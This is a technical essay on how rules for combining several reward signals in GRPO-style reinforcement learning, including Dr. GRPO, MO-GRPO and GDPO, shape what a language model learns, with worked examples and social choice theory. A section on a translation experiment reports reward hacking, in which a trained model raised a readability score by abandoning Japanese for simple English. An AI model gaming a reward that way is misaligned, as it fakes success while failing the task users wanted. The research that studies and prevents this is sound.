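# How the rule for combining several rewards changes which behaviour a language model learns

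## How several scores become one training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to write from a large body of text. The model produces several answers to a prompt, some procedure scores each one, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. The model has no correct answer to imitate, so whatever it learns at this stage comes from the scores.

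An answer often has more than one score. One program may check whether the final result is right and another whether the layout is as requested, while several other language models grade the text for clarity or safety. But the parameter change requires a single number per answer. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns the scores into that number. Given the same scores, one sensible rule can reinforce an answer that another sensible rule suppresses.

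### From scores to advantages

Much of this training uses an algorithm with the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model samples a *group* of $G$ answers, 64 of them in that work. A *reward source* then scores every answer. The term covers anything that can do so: a rule, a reward model (a neural network that has learned to predict people's preferences) or a *judge* (a language model with instructions to grade). If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its *advantage* is

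$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger number means a stronger push. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the answer receives the same advantage, and a limit in the formula discourages large jumps in any one update. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, needed a second network of similar size to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and lets the other answers to the same prompt serve as the baseline.

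If a model gives four answers to a maths problem and only the first and last are right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If the last answer had been wrong too, the mean would fall to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The first answer would then get about +1.73, even though its text is the same, and each wrong answer would get about −0.58. In general, when a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. In a group of sixteen, a correct answer gets about +3.87 if it is the only one and about +0.26 if fifteen are correct.

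These figures follow *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025), which divides by $G$ when computing the standard deviation. Some other work divides by $G-1$, which would turn the +1 above into +0.87 and the +1.73 into +1.5 but would not change any sign. Vojnovic and Yun also point out some consequences of the formula that matter once there are several rewards. If all answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse −1, however small the gap.

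### Where the several scores come from, and where they meet

DeepSeek's experience shows why one score is rarely enough. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because it made the output easier to read. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) say developers more widely use several rewards for a similar reason. Users want answers that are efficient, safe and coherent as well as accurate, and developers write a reward for each quality.

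*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes methods that replace one opaque score with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge marks separately. A developer can see why an answer scored badly and adjust one criterion without changing the rest, but has more scores to combine.

Some of the combining happens before the language model's training starts. To train a reward model, a developer collects comparisons from many raters and fits one score $r$ to each answer to make those comparisons probable. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $e^{r(a)}/(e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)})$. If 60 raters in 100 prefer $a$, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(60/40), about 0.41. A hundred like-minded raters who each lean slightly towards $a$ would produce the same gap, so the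 fitted score doesn't show whether raters disagree or share a weak preference. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, object that this method aggregates preferences implicitly and rather opaquely. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) similarly argues that any reward model fitted to several people's comparisons is an aggregation rule, usually one that nobody has consciously picked. Raters can also be models. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek asked an earlier model to compare each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled, averaged the four verdicts, and kept only the pairs with a gap of more than one point.

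Several judges or reward models may also score the same answer on the same quality. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models mark each sample answer against each criterion, and the median mark becomes the target for training a judge. Suppose three of them give 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The median is 0.8 and the mean is about 0.53. The median protects against one model's mistake, but it would also discard the mark of the only model that had detected a real fault, and anyone using the combined mark cannot tell which happened.

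Then there is the combination of different objectives, such as correctness with brevity. Here the common practice, according to Liu and colleagues, is to add all the rewards and apply the GRPO formula to the total, a procedure that goes by the name *summed-reward GRPO* in what follows. R1's last stage of training worked from such a sum, with terms for reasoning, general quality and language. Rubric methods mostly use a weighted version,

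$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K$$

with $s_k$ for the mark on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ for its weight, though Shan and Shao's survey also lists methods that multiply the scores of successive reasoning steps or learn the combination from data. In TRL, an open-source training library, the whole question comes down to one setting. By default, the documentation in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* explains, the software sums the rewards and then normalises the total, with weight 1 for every reward; a user can switch to normalising each reward first and summing afterwards.

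Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that treating objectives one at a time is safe only when preferences are separable, meaning that how much a person values one quality does not depend on the others. Helpfulness and harmlessness may not be separable, since a very helpful answer to some questions carries some risk of harm.

### Answers as candidates, reward sources as voters

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision, offers terms for this problem. The answers in a group correspond to candidates, the reward sources to voters, and the aggregation rule to the voting rule. The main lesson of the analogy is that the winner depends on the voting rule as well as the ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three candidates, A, B and C, in which three standard rules elect three different winners from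 the same 23 ballots. A rule that awards two points for a first place and one for a second elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, who has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs elects B.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how elections differ from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where raters' comparisons train a reward model. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks them all. In RLHF, a rater sees only a few of the endless possible texts, yet the reward model must be able to score any text, including those no rater has seen. Within a GRPO group, each reward source usually scores every answer, much as a voter would rank every candidate. The other differences remain, and some are more pronounced.

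Training uses every answer in the group, not only the best one. Each answer gets a signed amount, which is positive and reinforces the answer if its total is above the group's mean, and negative and suppresses it if its total is below. Suppose four answers have totals of 10, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6.5, so the second-best answer gets about −0.24 and becomes less likely, even though it scored higher than two of the other three. If the best answer had scored 7 instead of 10, the second-best would have got about +0.30. A voting rule that reliably picks the right winner could therefore still be a poor training rule if it gives the other answers the wrong sign.

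The model being trained also generates the candidates, so unlike in an ordinary vote, where the candidates are fixed, each update changes what the next group is likely to contain. If the model begins to favour short answers, later groups will consist mostly of short answers, and their scores for brevity will differ less and less. A kind of answer that the model never samples cannot be reinforced, even if every source would have scored it highly.

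Training applies the aggregation rule many times. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, for a total of 332,800 groups and more than five million scored answers. A consistent bias in the rule can shape the finished model even if it is too slight to notice in any one group, because it doesn't cancel out over that many groups as random scoring errors tend to.

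### Rankings, scores and comparability

Reward sources usually supply scores, which contain more information than the rankings or first choices that voters supply in most elections. If a judge grades three answers 9, 8 and 2, the scores show that the first two are close and the third is far behind, while a ranking would keep only the order. Social choice theorists call rules that use only order *ordinal* and rules that use distances *cardinal*. The type of rule affects how much influence each source has. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), a mathematical analysis of networks of learning agents, finds that an agent that doubles its rewards doubles its contribution under a cardinal rule, while under an ordinal rule its contribution stays within a fixed bound whatever the scale.

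Whether the extra information in scores is useful depends on *comparability*, which is whether one point from one reward source means the same as one point from another. For example, answer A is correct and gets 4 out of 10 for brevity, while answer B is wrong and gets 6. If correctness is worth 1 or 0, the totals are 5 and 6, so A gets an advantage of −1 and B gets +1. Rescaling brevity to run from 0 to 1 changes the totals to 1.4 and 0.6 and swaps the advantages, even though the answers and everyone's opinion of them are the same.

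The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* makes the idea precise by specifying which changes to the numbers preserve their information. Its definitions concern people's welfare, but they also apply to reward scores. Let $W_i$ be the scores from source $i$. If the scores are cardinal but not comparable across sources, replacing each $W_i$ by $a_i W_i + b_i$ loses no information, where the positive factor $a_i$ and the constant $b_i$ can differ between sources. *Unit comparability* is the stronger assumption that all sources share one factor $a$, although the constants may still differ. This assumption makes a sum meaningful, because a one-point gain from one source can then offset a one-point loss from another.

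Summed-reward GRPO fits the second definition exactly. Adding a constant to any one source leaves the advantages unchanged because GRPO subtracts the group mean. Multiplying all the sources by the same positive factor also leaves them unchanged because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But rescaling only one source, as in the brevity example, can change the advantages' signs. A developer who adds raw rewards therefore assumes unit comparability, knowingly or not. Giving up comparability altogether also has a drawback, because Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result in the field, then applies.

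Developers can seldom measure whether rewards from different sources are comparable. Mostly they make them comparable by choosing the scales. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues on teaching a model to call outside software, the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1, so fixing the format is worth a sixth of the full correctness range. That ratio may be reasonable, but choosing it is a value judgement. Scores from judges are even harder to compare. Two judges can share a ten-point scale while one gives only sixes, sevens and eights and the other uses the full range, so a one-point difference from the first may be worth more than a one-point difference from the second.

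### Five positions

Researchers have proposed rules that make quite different assumptions on these matters, and the proposals fall into five broad positions.

- Add the raw scores, since the designer who set the scales and weights has already stated what a point of each reward is worth.
- Give every reward the same spread within the group before adding, as GDPO does, so that a reward does not dominate merely because its numbers vary more.
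- Throw away the distances and count rankings, crediting an answer for each rival it beats in the manner of the Borda count, because scores from different sources have no common unit.
- Put one reward first and count the others only when an answer passes a threshold on it, so that good formatting can never make up for a wrong result.
- Treat the average of several reward models with caution, and mark an answer down when they disagree about it, because a high score from one model alone may be that model's mistake.

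## The case for adding the raw scores

With a plain weighted sum, the designer can see how much each reward counts relative to the others. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every 100 tokens of length incurs a penalty of 0.05. A correct answer then offsets the penalty for 2,000 tokens. Colleagues can work out that figure from the code, argue that it is too high, and change it. An algorithm that rescales the rewards during training replaces this trade-off with others that nobody chose and that may differ from prompt to prompt.

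The sum also gives training a fixed objective. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a model that maximises its expected total reward maximises

$$J(\pi) = w_1\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[s_1] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[s_2] + \dots + w_K\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[s_K]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's *policy*, meaning the probability it gives each possible answer, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[s_k]$ is its average score on criterion $k$. The expression does not depend on group size or on which answers happened to share a group. A developer can estimate $J$ on fresh prompts before and after training, and a rise means the model has improved by the designer's own standard. An answer with a total of 5 stays one point ahead of an answer with a total of 4 whatever else the model samples, so the sum satisfies what social choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Linear weights are "by far the most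 popular" way of reducing several objectives to one in sequential decision problems, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

### Harsanyi's theorem

The classical argument for adding comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how to rank lotteries over outcomes that affect several people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the three premises of his theorem roughly as follows.

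- Each individual's ranking of the lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. One can then give every outcome a number, the individual's utility, so that a lottery ranks higher exactly when its probability-weighted average is higher.
- The overall ranking obeys the same axioms.
- If every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if someone also finds it better, it is better overall. This is the *ex-ante Pareto* principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.

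It follows that overall utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, $u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$, with positive weights $a_i$.

The theorem fits language models fairly well, because a policy is a lottery over answers. The reward sources take the place of the individuals, and the developer's judgement takes the place of the overall ranking. If each source ranks policies by expected score, and the developer is coherent about risk and never goes against a ranking that all the sources share, then the developer is maximising a weighted sum of expected scores, even if they never wrote one down.

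*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the sum using an example with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. Let the overall value be 1 if each gets a banana and 0 if each gets a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is $a$, which means she is indifferent between the apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, $s$, is defined in the same way. The problem is to find $x$, the overall value if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

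A coin toss can decide what Ann and Bob get in two ways. Under the "both or neither" toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives each a coconut. Under the "one or the other" toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of her apple and Bob an even chance of his strawberry, so by ex-ante Pareto they are equally good. "Both or neither" is worth $x/2$. Let $w$ be the overall value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and $v$ the overall value of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. When Bob gets a coconut either way, the overall ranking matches Ann's, so her apple is worth $aw$. By the same reasoning, Bob's strawberry is worth $sv$. "One or the other" is therefore worth $(aw + sv)/2$, and since the two tosses are equally good, $x = aw + sv$.

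The theorem's premises do not fix $w$ and $v$, so somebody has to judge how good it is for Ann to get her best outcome while Bob gets his worst. The utilities also have no natural unit. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten does not change her ranking, so the formula holds only for suitably chosen scales, as Greaves points out. The economist Amartya Sen also objected that Harsanyi's weights might change whenever the utilities do. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answers this by adding IIA as a premise and proving that one set of weights must then serve for all utilities. This result does not determine the size of those weights, and equal weights need a separate assumption of symmetry.

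The expected-utility premise is also a strong assumption about a reward source. If a judge's grades are utilities, a guaranteed 5 out of 10 must be as good as an even chance of 0 or 10. Few grading instructions mention this, but a developer who averages the grades is assuming it.

### What GRPO does to the sum

Summed-reward GRPO starts from the designer's total and then divides by the group's standard deviation. This preserves the order of the answers and the ratios between the gaps within a group, but not the relative sizes of gaps in different groups. In the tool-calling example, correctness is scored from −3 to 3 and format is scored 0 or 1. If all four answers to one prompt are fully correct but two have the wrong format, the totals are 4, 4, 3, 3. If all four answers to another prompt have the right format but two are completely wrong, the totals are 4, 4, −2, −2. The advantages are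 +1, +1, −1, −1 for both prompts, so GRPO penalizes the format error as much as the wrong answer, even though the designer's rewards penalize the wrong answer six times as much.

Vojnovic and Yun work out the policy that such training would reach if it continued until further updates changed nothing. Their analysis ignores GRPO's limit on the size of an update but includes its penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training. The result depends on group size.

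In a group of two, only the sign of the reward difference counts, so an answer's expected advantage is its chance of beating a random answer from the same model minus its chance of losing. Training on pairs therefore maximises a win rate, much as methods that learn from pairwise comparisons do, and the answer with the higher win rate can have the lower expected reward. Suppose a judge gives answer A 10 points with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, and always gives answer B 1 point. A has the higher expected reward, 4 against 1, but B wins 60% of the comparisons. If the model initially gives each answer half the time and $\beta = 0.04$, then by Vojnovic and Yun's formula the trained model gives B about 91% of the time.

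As the group grows, its mean and standard deviation approach those of the whole policy, and the expected advantage of an answer $o$ approaches

$$\frac{r(o) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\sigma_\pi}$$

where $r(o)$ is its expected reward and $\sigma_\pi$ the standard deviation of reward under the current policy. With the same erratic judge, very large groups favour A. Expected reward is back in the numerator, but the model's own behaviour determines the denominator. As the model concentrates on one answer, $\sigma_\pi$ shrinks, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy counts for less and less against the reward.

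Ordinary RLHF maximises expected reward minus a penalty of the same general kind, and its best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(o) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

Statisticians call this *logarithmic pooling*, a weighted geometric average of two probability distributions, one from the reference model and one from the rewards. If $r$ is a weighted sum, the exponential splits into one factor per reward, and the relative odds of two answers depend only on their own rewards and their own starting probabilities. GRPO's policy is instead

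$$\pi(o) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)}{1 - A(o)/\beta}$$

where $A(o)$ is the expected advantage of $o$ against the policy's other answers, so those answers affect the odds too.

The two formulas can give very different policies. Suppose a model has two answers that it initially gives equally often, with fixed rewards that differ by 0.01, and $\beta$ is again 0.04. Under logarithmic pooling, the better answer rises from 50% to about 56%. Under GRPO, it rises to about 98% with groups of two and to more than 99.9% with very large groups. The GRPO percentages would be the same if the gap were 1 point or 100. A designer who set a small gap because the difference hardly mattered would be surprised to get such a strong preference.

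### Dropping the division

The remedy is to leave the division out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, propose this in a variant with the name Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", whose advantage is simply

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

Dr. GRPO was designed for single-reward training on mathematics. It stops dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. If one answer in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24; if eight are correct, it is 0.5. Dividing by these values about doubles the first question's weight relative to the second, compared with their weights in the expected-reward objective. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's contribution by its length, which had penalised long wrong answers less than short ones.

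Subtracting the mean does no comparable harm. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the expected update for right-or-wrong rewards and finds that it is $(G-1)/G$ times the direction that most increases the average pass rate. With 16 answers per prompt, the factor is 15/16 for every prompt, so it changes the speed of learning but not the objective. Vojnovic and Yun find the same factor for rewards in general, including weighted sums. In the tool-calling example, the advantages become ±0.5 for the format slip and ±3 for the wrong answer, which restores the designer's six-to-one ratio.

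This restores only the reward part of RLHF. GRPO's penalty behaves like a Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) taken in the opposite direction from usual. Vojnovic and Yun show that a developer who wants logarithmic pooling must correct the penalty as well. Some developers use no penalty, as when Liu, Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero. The division then matters mainly because all prompts share the same parameters, and it determines which prompts most influence how those parameters change.

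GPG and AAPO also don't divide by the standard deviation, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists them with Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues report in *GDPO* that DeepSeek-V3.2 skips the division too. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) treat the three methods as different ways of handling the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the groups in which it is zero.

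The experimental case is weaker than the mathematical one. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and found that Dr. GRPO stopped answers from growing longer and made wrong answers much shorter. But they removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation together, and removing the division by length is the more likely cause. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small ablation on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, an average lead smaller than the difference between the two runs. Both experiments used a single right-or-wrong reward, so they provide little evidence about adding several rewards. In the *GDPO* tool-calling experiment, the model trained without the division by standard deviation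 never produced the correct format.

### Trade-offs that a sum can miss

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. Researchers in multi-objective learning commonly criticise linear weights because some Pareto-optimal policies may not maximise any weighted sum, a limitation that *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as well known. Suppose a model can answer a delicate question in three ways. A blunt answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for safety, and a careful answer scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the careful answer always totals 4 and the better of the other two totals at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the careful answer score highest.

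A language model need not give the same answer every time. If it gives the blunt answer half the time and refuses otherwise, it averages 5 on both rewards and scores higher than the careful answer on each. Because the model can randomise, the set of average scores it can reach is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that for randomised policies this set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and that varying the weights then recovers all the Pareto-optimal policies.

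One practical difficulty remains, which is that the weights alone cannot hold a model at a half-and-half mixture of the blunt answer and the refusal. A weighted sum always has an optimum at a corner, as *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes for a related class of problems, and the other Pareto-optimal points are mixtures of corners. With equal weights, the blunt answer, the refusal and every mixture of them tie at 5, but a slight change in the weights makes one pure answer the only optimum. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can hold the model at the mixture.

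The more serious problem is that each user sees one answer, not the average. Half the users of the randomising model get something unsafe and the other half get nothing useful. A developer who wants each answer to be acceptable on both counts might score it by the lower of its two marks, which gives the careful answer 4 and the others 0. It then matters whether the rule is applied before or after averaging, a distinction that *gTLO* (2022) draws for non-linear rules in general. The lower of the randomising model's two averages is 5, but the average of its lower marks is 0. A weighted sum gives the same result in either order, so it cannot express the requirement that each answer be acceptable on both counts.

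One model might give answers that are both correct and safe half the time and neither the other half, while a second gives answers that are correct but unsafe half the time and safe but incorrect the other half. Each reward has the same average for both models, and so does any weighted sum. A developer may reasonably prefer the first model, since at least some of its answers are usable, but this preference violates ex-ante Pareto. A defender of sums can add a further reward for answers that are both correct and safe. This works, but the sum then depends on a non-linear rule written into one of its terms.

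### Rewards without a natural unit

The opening argument depends on the designer knowing how much a point of each reward should count. This is plausible for a rule that checks correctness or counts tokens, because the designer set the scale. But Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) note in *MO-GRPO* that the scale of a learned reward model is often unclear, and they prove that Dr. GRPO, like GRPO, is sensitive to a change of scale in one reward. Removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't solve this problem, because it preserves whatever total the developer supplies, even when one reward dominates that total only because its numbers vary most.

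The scores from a reward model fitted to comparisons do have a kind of unit. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, a 60–40 split among raters gave a gap of 0.41; a 95–5 split would give 2.94. The gap measures how often raters agree, but a sum of rewards should weight each difference by how much it matters. Raters may split 95–5 over which answer has better punctuation and 60–40 over which gives better medical advice. Adding the raw scores would then give the difference in punctuation about seven times the weight of the difference in medical advice.

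Defenders of the sum can answer that this calls for calibration, the same judgement that Harsanyi's theorem does not settle. A developer can take a correct answer with a low score from the reward model and a wrong answer with a high one, and adjust the scores until neither answer seems preferable. This shows how many reward-model points correctness is worth, at least for answers like the ones compared, though training may soon produce other kinds. Liu, Chen and colleagues observe that the penalty for leaving the reference policy helps to keep a model near the answers on which its reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker does not need this protection.

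## The case for giving every reward equal spread

MO-GRPO and GDPO, two variants of GRPO, rescale rewards automatically instead of relying on manual calibration. Within each group, they normalise each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before adding the rewards together. This *per-reward normalisation* gives a reward model that scores from −20 to 20 the same spread as a format check that returns 0 or 1.

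### How the most variable reward comes to dominate

Because GRPO subtracts the group mean, a reward's influence on the total comes only from how much it varies within the group. Ichihara and colleagues measure this influence by the correlation between a reward and the advantage, which is close to 1 if the advantage follows that reward closely and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Their Theorem 1 gives the correlation under summed-reward GRPO for very large groups:

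$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total, and $X_i$ is the sum of reward $i$'s covariances with the other rewards. $X_i$ is positive if the other rewards tend to rise and fall with reward $i$.

If the rewards are independent, $X_i$ is zero and the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Suppose there are two independent rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+25}$, about 5.10. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is 1/5.10, or 0.20, and the second's is 5/5.10, or 0.98. Squaring the correlations gives each reward's share of the variation in the advantage, about 4% for the first and 96% for the second. Dr. GRPO has the same correlations, since dividing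 a total by a constant does not change its correlations with the rewards.

MO-GRPO divides before adding:

$$A^{\mathrm{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

With $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 for both rewards in the example. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the advantage. In the earlier example of a correct answer with 4 out of 10 for brevity and a wrong answer with 6, the choice of scale decided which answer training reinforced. Under MO-GRPO, each answer scores higher on one reward and lower on the other, and these differences cancel, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

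*CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a more limited change. In its worked example of four attempts with three rewards, one reward supplies about 91% of the sum that determines GRPO's denominator. *CorrGRPO* instead bases the denominator on correlations, which do not depend on scale, and leaves the designer's total in the numerator. The trade-offs between rewards within a group therefore stay as the designer set them, but if one reward dominates because its scale was badly chosen, it still dominates.

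Whether equal spread is an improvement depends on why one reward varies more than another. Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a simulated choice among 50 options, each with a hidden quality. Three rewards measured that quality with random noise, whose standard deviation was 10 for the first reward, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The second also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. Over five runs, MO-GRPO found good options sooner than GRPO and Dr. GRPO. A plain sum gave the most weight to the first reward because it had the widest spread, even though it was the least informative. But a reward can also vary widely because the answers differ on something important, and equal spread shrinks that reward just as much.

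### A readability score that rewarded English

In a more realistic test, Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was jReadability, a score for how easy a Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, then compared each trained model's translations with the original model's. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were as follows.

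| | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Summed-reward GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model learned to raise readability by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped using Japanese altogether. For one translation, it produced a simple English sentence with a readability score of 0.99. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the behaviour it was meant to measure. The difference in spread that led to this was not extreme. For Llama's translations of the test texts, the standard deviation of readability was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of BLEURT, depending on the type of text.

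The results were similar for translation into Chinese, which used a different readability score. The original Llama model failed to answer in Chinese 14.7% of the time. After training, it failed 68.7% of the time with GRPO, 70.7% with Dr. GRPO and 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

Two further experiments suggest that the fault was in the rewards' scales and definitions, and that normalising within each group is only one way to fix it. In the first, Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output that was not Chinese. GRPO's share of such output fell to 1.2%, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% that MO-GRPO reached with the same penalty. In the second, they measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those fixed figures throughout training. This worked almost as well as MO-GRPO and led to no reward hacking. They conclude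 that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising group by group. That result is compatible with using a weighted sum, since the rewards can be given fixed scales and still be summed. However, the right figures vary with the type of text and have to be measured in a separate pass over the data.

The size of the benefit also depended on the model. MO-GRPO had the highest win rate with all three small models, but with the larger Qwen2.5-7B, plain GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 with no loss of translation quality, so there was no hacking to prevent. Equal spread can also keep a model from improving when rewards conflict. In a test on general instructions, one reward came from a reward model that tends to favour long answers and the other from closeness to a reference length. After training with MO-GRPO, Llama scored 5.28 on the reward model, against 5.26 before, and its length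 score stayed at 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for two conflicting goals, though they acknowledge that equal weights are a poor fit for unequal priorities such as safety and style. A developer who cared more about quality than length would have gained almost nothing from the training.

### Ties that the sum cannot break

Liu and colleagues arrived at per-reward normalisation from a different objection, which is that GRPO gives the same advantages to groups that deserve different ones. Their method, GDPO, first normalises each reward within the group, as MO-GRPO does. It then adds the results with whatever weights the developer has chosen:

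$$A = w_1 A_1 + w_2 A_2 + \dots + w_K A_K$$

Finally, it normalises these sums across the whole batch, which is all the groups that contribute to one update. This keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards, and some training runs failed without it. Each group's advantages already average zero, so this step just divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. In their code, Liu and colleagues also add 0.0001 to each standard deviation, so that a reward on which all answers tie contributes zero instead of causing a division by zero.

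Their main illustration is a group of two answers with two yes-or-no rewards, so that each answer meets none, one or both. The table gives the advantages of the worse and the better answer, with GDPO's before the batch step. (Liu and colleagues divide by $G-1$ in the standard deviation, so their figures for GRPO and GDPO are 0.71 and 1.41 in place of 1 and 2.)

| Rewards met by each answer | Summed-reward GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GDPO |
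|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| the same number | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO and Dr. GRPO both distinguish an answer that wins on both rewards from one that wins on a single reward, while GRPO does not. In every row of the table, GDPO's figures are exactly twice Dr. GRPO's. The batch step removes this constant factor, so the two methods give the same training signal for two answers and yes-or-no rewards. The table is therefore a good argument against dividing the total reward by its standard deviation, but it gives no reason to divide each reward by its own standard deviation.

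The argument for GDPO therefore has to rest on larger groups of answers. Liu and colleagues count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO can produce more, and the gap widens as the number of answers or rewards grows. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that when the rewards are summed first, an answer's own rewards affect its advantage only through their weighted total. Any two combinations with the same total therefore get the same advantage within a group, whereas normalising each reward separately generally gives them different ones.

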